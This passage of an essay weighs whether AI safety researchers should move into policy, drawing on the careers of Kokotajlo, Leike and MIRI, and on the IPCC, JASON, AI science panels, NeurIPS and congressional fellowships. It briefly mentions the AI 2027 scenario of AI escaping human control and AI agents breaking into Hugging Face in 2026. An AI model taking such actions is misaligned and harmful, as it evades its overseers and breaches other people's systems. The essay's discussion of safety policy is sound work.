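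He then founded the AI Futures Project, and in April 2025 he and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI takes over AI research and then escapes human control. The next month, US vice president JD Vance said in an interview that he had read it, but he did not adopt its recommendations. Some forecasters thought its dates were far too early, though those dates look less extreme in late 2026 compared with forecasts such as Benjamin Todd's. Kokotajlo's group is still publishing forecasts. He might have written a similar story at OpenAI, but the company probably wouldn't have let him publish it.

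Leike had co-led OpenAI's superalignment team, which was looking for ways to control AI far more capable than people. When he resigned, he wrote a few social media posts saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Newspapers around the world quoted the posts. Less than two weeks later, he joined Anthropic to continue the same work.

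Leike stayed in research because he thought it could succeed. In 2022 he had argued that people do not need to solve alignment for very powerful AI by themselves. They need to build a system good enough to help with alignment research, and then check its work, since judging a solution is generally easier than finding one. Someone who believes this has a strong reason to work where the best models are. Bengio would reply that Leike's work also helps Anthropic sell its next model.

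Both choices fit the researchers' comparative advantages. Kokotajlo was best at forecasting and explaining, which he could do better as an independent. Leike was one of the few people who could lead a large alignment team, which requires access to a frontier company's models. His posts also suggest that a specialist can sometimes have a public effect in an afternoon, though these depended on his resignation from OpenAI, which he could not repeat.

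### A research institute turns to campaigning

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) about 25 years ago. For most of that time, MIRI worked on mathematical theory, such as how a reasoning system should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved. At the end of 2020, it reported that its main research programme had largely failed. In January 2024, it announced that it would now prioritise policy and communication. Its leaders had concluded that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time and that only an international halt would give people a chance. The team working on MIRI's older mathematical questions left the same year.

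MIRI estimated that the research it gave up had little chance of preventing a disaster. Given that estimate, the decision was sensible, but it is not an example for a researcher whose work is going well. If MIRI was wrong about alignment, the loss could be large, because few other people were working on the same mathematics.

The main product of the change is the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published in September 2025 and for which Soares had sought endorsements in Washington. It became a *New York Times* bestseller and reached far more people than a paper on logic would have, although the newspaper's own reviewer found it exasperating. It did not unite even those who were already worried about AI. The philosopher William MacAskill, who is one of them, thought it relied too heavily on an analogy with evolution and on AI improving in a sudden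 leap.

Public opinion has moved towards MIRI's position since then, but probably more because of the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 than because of any book. Soares was still calling for a halt that summer, but no government has adopted one.

### What these careers cannot show

Hinton's and Bengio's careers are a poor guide to other researchers' prospects, because almost no researcher has a Nobel Prize or could ask two governments for CAN$300 million. The careers in this section are also a skewed sample, since people know about them because the person was famous or something newsworthy happened.

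Suppose 100 researchers move into policy, and ten of them have a large effect. Journalists write about nine of those ten, but only three of the 90 who achieve little. A reader will find 12 cases, nine of them successful, and may conclude that the move works three times out of four, when the true figure is one in ten. Burns's four days as director made the news because he was running an agency, but journalists are unlikely to write about a junior adviser who spends two years writing notes that nobody reads.

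Even Szilard failed when conditions were against him. In July 1945 he organised a petition asking Truman not to use the bomb on Japan until he had made the surrender terms public and given Japan a chance to accept them. Dozens of scientists at his laboratory signed it, but it apparently never reached the president. Szilard's expertise was the same three months later, but he had far more success because the subject was no longer secret and Congress had a bill to debate. Looking only at the second campaign makes it easy to overlook how much his success depended on timing.

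The research that people gave up is harder still to assess. If Christiano's theoretical work had, say, a 5% chance of solving a central problem in alignment, then there was a 95% chance that his move to government lost nothing and a 5% chance that it lost something enormously valuable, and nobody could tell afterwards which had happened. The gains from a move, such as a speech, a law or a new organisation, are visible, so a list of careers will generally make moving look better than it is.

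Stories about people who stayed have a similar flaw, since nobody can know what Leike would have achieved as a campaigner or an official. A fairer comparison would follow researchers who narrowly won a place on a policy fellowship and those who narrowly missed one, and count both their later papers and any policy changes.

### Late and early in a career

When Hinton left Google, he was famous, he could afford to lose his salary, and by his own account he was becoming less productive as a researcher. This made leaving easier for him than it would be for a 30-year-old who is doing excellent work and has neither fame nor savings.

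Age alone is a poor guide to how much research someone gives up by changing roles. In 2016, Roberta Sinatra and colleagues studied the publications of thousands of scientists and found that a scientist's most cited paper was equally likely to come anywhere in the sequence of their papers. Scientists tend to publish their biggest successes early in their careers because they publish more papers then. An older researcher who still publishes a lot could therefore lose as much by changing roles as a younger one.

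The loss to research may be largest when someone changes roles in the middle of a career. A student has not yet acquired the rare skills, and somebody close to retirement has already used them for decades. Christiano moved mid-career, after he had learned to lead alignment research and with most of his working life ahead of him. If AI can do most research within a few years, these differences shrink, because a researcher of 35 and one of 70 would both have only a few years left in which their own research mattered. The older one would still be better known.

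Young researchers can sometimes rely on a group's reputation when they have none of their own. The National WWII Museum quotes a legal scholar who wrote in 1948 that the scientists who lobbied Congress were "mostly young" and "political unknowns". Legislators listened because the scientists had worked on the atomic bomb. A junior researcher at a frontier AI company may have some of the same authority when signing a letter with hundreds of colleagues, but probably much less after leaving to campaign alone.

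Famous scientists can also go back to research more easily if they change their minds. Bengio returned to technical work with his own organisation and a large budget. A young researcher who spends three years in a ministry will come back with no recent papers and have to compete for a job. But someone who tries policy for a few months before specialising loses little research time and may find out early that they are better at policy.

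## Can institutions let researchers contribute without leaving research?

Some institutions use scientists' expertise for a few hours, or a few weeks a year, and have staff organise everything else. The largest is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two United Nations bodies set up in 1988 to assess climate research for governments. It has 195 member states, and its authors are working scientists who volunteer their time.

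### How the climate panel writes a report

The IPCC's *Preparing Reports* describes how the panel plans a report and selects its authors. Experts draft an outline, and governments agree on the report's scope, schedule and budget. Governments and other approved organisations then nominate authors, and the panel's elected Bureau chooses among them. The Bureau looks first for expertise, but also for a mix of countries, men and women, and people with and without IPCC experience. For the seventh report, now in preparation, the IPCC (2025) appointed 664 people from 3,771 nominees.

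IPCC authors work on chapters in their own field, so a glaciologist can write about ice without learning about carbon taxes. Other experts comment on the first draft. The authors revise it and add a short summary for policymakers, and then experts and governments comment. Review editors check that the authors have dealt with every point. The sixth report drew 206,478 comments, according to the IPCC (2024), or about 280 for each of its authors and editors. Authors had to answer nearly all of them in writing.

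Finally, governments meet to approve the summary line by line. The meeting lasts five days and often runs into a sixth, and a scientist describes it as gruelling in ECO Magazine's *I Put Myself Through Hell as An IPCC Convening Lead Author*. When delegates find a sentence unclear, the authors suggest another consistent with the full report, and the authors can veto a change that misstates the science. Governments accept the long chapters as a whole, without negotiating the wording. The process is slow, but a government that has agreed to every sentence will find it awkward to dispute the science later.

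A reviewer can comment on one chapter and then return to research, but lead authors commit far more time. PreventionWeb's *Call for nominations* tells them to expect four meetings over two or three years, online drafting sessions, and two rounds of revision.

### Why the panel does not recommend policies

The IPCC describes its work as policy-relevant but "never policy-prescriptive". Scientists who write its reports can estimate how much a carbon tax would reduce emissions, but they cannot use the reports to tell countries to adopt one.

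The rule leaves the decision with governments, which makes them more willing to accept unwelcome findings, and it lets scientists take part without becoming advocates. Mahony, in *Policy Relevance and Neutrality*, traces the rule to the first report in 1990, when one of the panel's working groups was debating policy options. Several developing countries feared that a body with so many members from rich countries would design the climate treaty. The UN gave that job to a separate negotiating committee, and the panel began to present itself more firmly as a scientific body.

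People still disagree about where science ends and policy begins. A well-known IPCC diagram uses colours to show how risks grow as the world warms. A US government reviewer thought it came too close to telling countries what level of warming was dangerous, while a German reviewer wanted a later version to engage more with the proposed 2°C limit.

Authors can also influence policy through the options they include. Many scenarios in the fifth report relied on growing crops for fuel and burying the carbon dioxide, which hardly anyone had done on a large scale. Nobody recommended it, but governments increasingly included it in their plans. A neutral report on AI could similarly steer governments towards safety tests if it compared several kinds and never mentioned halting development.

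### Does consensus hide the worst outcomes?

In 2007 the IPCC projected that sea level would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by 2100. The range left out any acceleration in ice flow from Greenland and West Antarctica, because the models could not represent it. Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007), in *The Limits of Consensus*, objected that policymakers remember the numbers and overlook the caveats. The West Antarctic ice sheet alone could eventually raise sea level by about five metres, according to the extracts in Grist's *Climate change the limits of consensus*. Recent observations had made the ice sheets look less predictable, yet the top of the new range was lower than in the previous report.

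*A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008), a letter in reply, called several of these statements misleading. In *Climate change prediction* (2012), Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues looked at a wider set of predictions and concluded that climate scientists lean towards caution, which they called "erring on the side of least drama". Oppenheimer was one of those colleagues, so this is not independent support. But the IPCC did change its practice. In 2021 it wrote that, with very high emissions, it could not rule out a sea-level rise approaching two metres by 2100. A consensus report can therefore include an extreme outcome if its authors are willing to call it possible but very uncertain.

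This problem would be worse in AI because, as Bommasani points out, AI experts disagree most about extreme risks. A panel that published only what everyone accepted might write at length about biased hiring software and hardly at all about losing control of AI. Safety researchers would then have given up months of research for a report that barely covered their subject. It would be better to publish the range of expert opinion, including the pessimistic end.

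The IPCC is also far too slow to copy exactly. A full set of reports takes five to seven years, and a five-year-old assessment of AI models would be useless to a regulator. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that governments failed at six in-person meetings in a row to agree when to publish the next set. On 4 December they put off the decision until March. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* explains that many countries want all three main reports in time for a review of climate goals in 2028, but India, Saudi Arabia and others say that poorer countries need longer to contribute. Oppenheimer and colleagues suggested short reports by small teams, perhaps competing with one another, because full assessments are "a major drain on participants".

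The reports influence governments. Carbon Brief notes that the fifth report is credited with informing the temperature goal in the Paris Agreement. But New Economic Thinking's *The Role of the IPCC in Assessing Actionable Evidence for Climate Policymaking* finds that policymakers typically use the reports to justify acting on climate change rather than to design their policies, which leaves the design to people in government.

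### JASON's summer studies

JASON takes a smaller group of scientists for a shorter time. Its few dozen members, mostly academics, have advised the US government since 1960, largely on defence. They meet for about six weeks each summer, usually in California. Government agencies bring them questions, often secret ones, and a nonprofit contractor handles the administration. Members hear briefings, work in small groups, write their reports and return to their universities by autumn. The work takes about an eighth of the year, but many professors do most of their research in the summer, so they may lose more than an eighth of their output.

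In 1995 the government asked JASON whether the United States could keep its nuclear weapons reliable without test explosions, even very small ones. A team under the physicist Sidney Drell answered that it could, and that August President Clinton backed a complete ban on testing. Other advisers mattered too, including the heads of the weapons laboratories. But answering the question took people who understood research-level physics and whose budgets did not depend on the result. Whether to trust an AI company's safety test is a similar question.

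The work sometimes helps research as well. At a JASON study in 1982, William Happer proposed shining a laser at a layer of sodium high in the atmosphere to create an artificial star, which telescopes could use to correct for blurring. Astronomers had to wait about a decade because the government kept the idea secret, but they now use it at several of the world's largest observatories.

JASON chooses its own members, and that independence has cost it funding. In 2002 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, stopped funding the group after JASON refused to admit three people DARPA had proposed. Another Pentagon office took over the funding. In 2019 the Pentagon ended JASON's main contract, and the agency responsible for nuclear weapons kept the group going.

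Brilliant outsiders can also misjudge a field. JASON, which has always had many physicists, advised the Pentagon in a 2017 study that artificial general intelligence was getting more attention than its progress deserved, though most AI researchers would have agreed at the time. A similar group for AI would need members who train and test models, but many of those people work for the companies it would have to assess.

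### Two scientific panels for AI

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report at a British summit in 2023. Bengio chaired it, and 96 experts contributed to the first full edition, published in January 2025. They included advisers nominated by 30 countries, the European Union, the UN and the OECD. Like the IPCC's authors, they summarised research without recommending policies, and they had administrative staff.

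The main difference is that governments could comment on the text but not negotiate it line by line. The writers made the final decisions and finished in little more than a year. A second edition followed in February 2026, after two short updates the previous autumn to keep up with new models. This process is faster, but it gives governments less of a stake in the result. The United States backed the first edition but not the second.

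The clearest sign that the International AI Safety Report has influenced a law is indirect. After California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he asked a group of academics for advice on regulating frontier AI. Bommasani was one of the lead writers of the group's report, which drew on the International AI Safety Report among many other sources and recommended more transparency and protection for whistleblowers. SB 53 included both, and its sponsor said he had relied on the academics' work. The academics influenced the law without leaving their universities, but they had an unusually receptive audience, since the governor had asked for their advice and needed a bill he could sign.

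The UN has also created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly agreed to it in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based, was one of the two against. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity and must produce an annual report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", a phrase taken almost directly from the IPCC. The panel is too new for anyone to trace a law to its work.

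### Could a conference do the job?

These reports collect evidence and record where experts already agree, but Bommasani thinks nobody helps AI researchers reach agreement on questions they still dispute. In his 2025 paper he proposes that NeurIPS, the leading machine learning conference, help them do this. Much of the field already gathers there every year, and more than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024.

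He suggests three inexpensive trials. A working group could meet throughout the year and present its conclusions at NeurIPS. The conference could also invite papers that try to resolve a disagreement, or hold a debate and survey researchers before and after it. Answering the survey would take a specialist a few minutes.

One of his topics is how to test AI models. The EU's AI Act requires companies to evaluate their most powerful general-purpose models with methods "reflecting the state of the art", but researchers have not agreed which methods those are. Researchers could settle which tests measure what they are supposed to and how much each costs to run, though politicians would still decide how much cost to impose.

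Bommasani expects many researchers to object that conferences should stay out of policy. He replies that NeurIPS already shapes scientific opinion by choosing which papers to accept, that it already invites papers on regulation, and that its scope has grown steadily since 1987. He would limit its policy work to questions that depend on technical expertise, such as which tests to trust, and not whether governments should regulate AI now.

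He cites an essay by Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, as an example of the wish to keep computer science apart from policy, but the essay's argument is narrower. In *How About We Don't Bring Our Whole Selves to the Classroom*, Barak (2025) describes campaigning publicly against antisemitism but never mentioning it in class. When he teaches cryptography, he assigns both writing by former intelligence officials and a "Crypto Anarchist Manifesto". He argues that research can show that vaccines work but not whether they should be compulsory, and that academics who claim authority over such choices lose the public's trust without gaining influence.

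Barak's evidence is thin. He cites a Gallup poll showing that the share of Republicans with confidence in higher education fell from a majority to 20% in about a decade, but universities became unpopular with Republicans for many reasons. Still, he says he wants AI policy to be based on science, and the line he draws between facts and choices is nearly the same as the IPCC's. A NeurIPS survey on whether a test works would not cross that line, but a resolution calling for a ban on superintelligence would.

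The other objection is that AI researchers disagree too much. Bommasani answers that climate scientists also disagreed fiercely before they reached a consensus, and that people who differ about the future can agree on how to measure the present. The second answer is much better. Climate scientists had long temperature records to argue over, while many disputes about AI concern systems that nobody has built. But two researchers who put the chance of catastrophe at 1% and 50% could still agree that a particular deception test is unreliable, which would help a regulator.

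Funding is a more awkward problem, because NeurIPS depends heavily on money from AI companies, and their employees attend in large numbers. Bommasani thinks the conference can manage this as it manages conflicts of interest in reviewing papers. Reviewers with a conflict can step aside, but there may be too few independent experts on frontier models for everyone with a conflict to do the same. Even academics often have ties to the companies. Barak, for example, has divided his time between Harvard and OpenAI since autumn 2025.

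### A year in a senator's office

A fellowship takes much more of a researcher's time, but it lets them learn how a government works from the inside. The machine learning researcher Kiri Wagstaff had spent 19 years at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory before advising Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona. Wagstaff (2025) recalls in *What I Learned as an AI Advisor in the U.S. Congress* that the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), which runs the fellowship, interviewed her on 15 August 2023, and that she was on a plane to Washington 15 days later. She was one of six fellows in a special group for AI.

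Wagstaff analysed AI bills, met companies and constituents, and trained the office's staff to use AI. She also worked on space and aviation. She proposed ideas for new laws, and Kelly chose among them. One became a bill for a national campaign to teach consumers what AI can and cannot do. Wagstaff had never written a bill before. She also needed a Republican senator to co-lead it with Kelly. Several offices declined, and one asked whether the bill could cost nothing. Mike Rounds of South Dakota agreed, and the two senators introduced it on 30 July 2024, near the end of her year.

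That Congress ended without passing it. In May 2025 four senators introduced a new version, merged with a similar bill. It kept the campaign but dropped the national strategy and provided no money, and two months later it was still waiting for a committee. One unfinished bill is a poor measure of the year, because Wagstaff may also have kept bad clauses out of other bills, and nobody can count those. But much of the work on this bill was negotiation, and a leading alignment researcher would have given up a year of research to do it.

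Congress also found a way to consult experts for a single afternoon. In late 2023 the Senate held nine private forums on AI, each with more than 20 experts from companies, universities, unions and elsewhere, compared with about three witnesses at an ordinary hearing. The forums led to a list of priorities that both parties supported. But with so many people in the room, no expert could say much, and somebody like Wagstaff had to turn the discussion into legislation.

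### Who goes back to research?

Fellowships and secondments, in which an employer lends someone to another organisation, differ most in what happens afterwards.

| Arrangement | Usual length | Who pays | Is there a job to go back to? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAAS fellowship in Congress | One year | AAAS or another scientific society | Only if the employer grants leave |
| TechCongress, which places technologists in Congress | About a year | The programme, from donations | Only if the employer grants leave |
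| Horizon, which places people in government and think tanks | One to two years | The programme, from donations | Only if the employer grants leave |
| Secondment from a university to a US agency | Up to two years, renewable once | The university or the agency, often both | Usually yes |

The fellowships cost Congress very little, and donors typically pay a fellow about $100,000 a year. A researcher at a frontier AI company could lose several times that in salary. Outside funding can also create suspicion. Politico reported in December 2023 that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and other technology companies had helped fund the AAAS group that included Wagstaff. The AAAS said the companies had no say in choosing or placing the fellows, but a senator with a fully independent adviser would not have to rely on that assurance.

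No comparable figures exist for how many fellows in each programme return to research. The AAAS says that roughly 40% to 50% of its fellows stay in policy and 20% to 25% return to the sector they came from. Many fellows presumably applied because they already wanted to leave their sector, so the fellowship may not have caused the move. Horizon openly aims to start people on policy careers, so it would count a fellow who never returned to research as a success.

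Wagstaff's group includes both outcomes. Serena Booth became a professor at Brown University and soon published a paper at a leading machine learning conference on consumer protection as a defence for AI safety. Wagstaff became an adviser on AI at Oregon State University, where she had already taught, and now helps its libraries teach people about AI. She had left NASA the year before the fellowship, so her work in Congress was not why she left the laboratory.

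Secondments are better at keeping people in research, because the university still employs them. The National Science Foundation, which funds much of American science, lets visiting scientists spend up to 50 days a year on their own research. Yarin Gal became a research director at what is now Britain's AI Security Institute in 2023 while remaining a professor at Oxford. Arrangements like Gal's suit testing institutes particularly well, because the work there is close enough to research for scientists to keep up with the field.

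A senator's office needs somebody every day, so researchers can't work there without leaving research. Wagstaff counted 36 AAAS fellows in Congress for about 90 openings, so more than half of the offices that wanted one went without. The best researchers would fill very few of those places, but competent graduates could fill many more. Wagstaff advises researchers who stay in their jobs to write a single page on a policy question and, if possible, deliver it in person.
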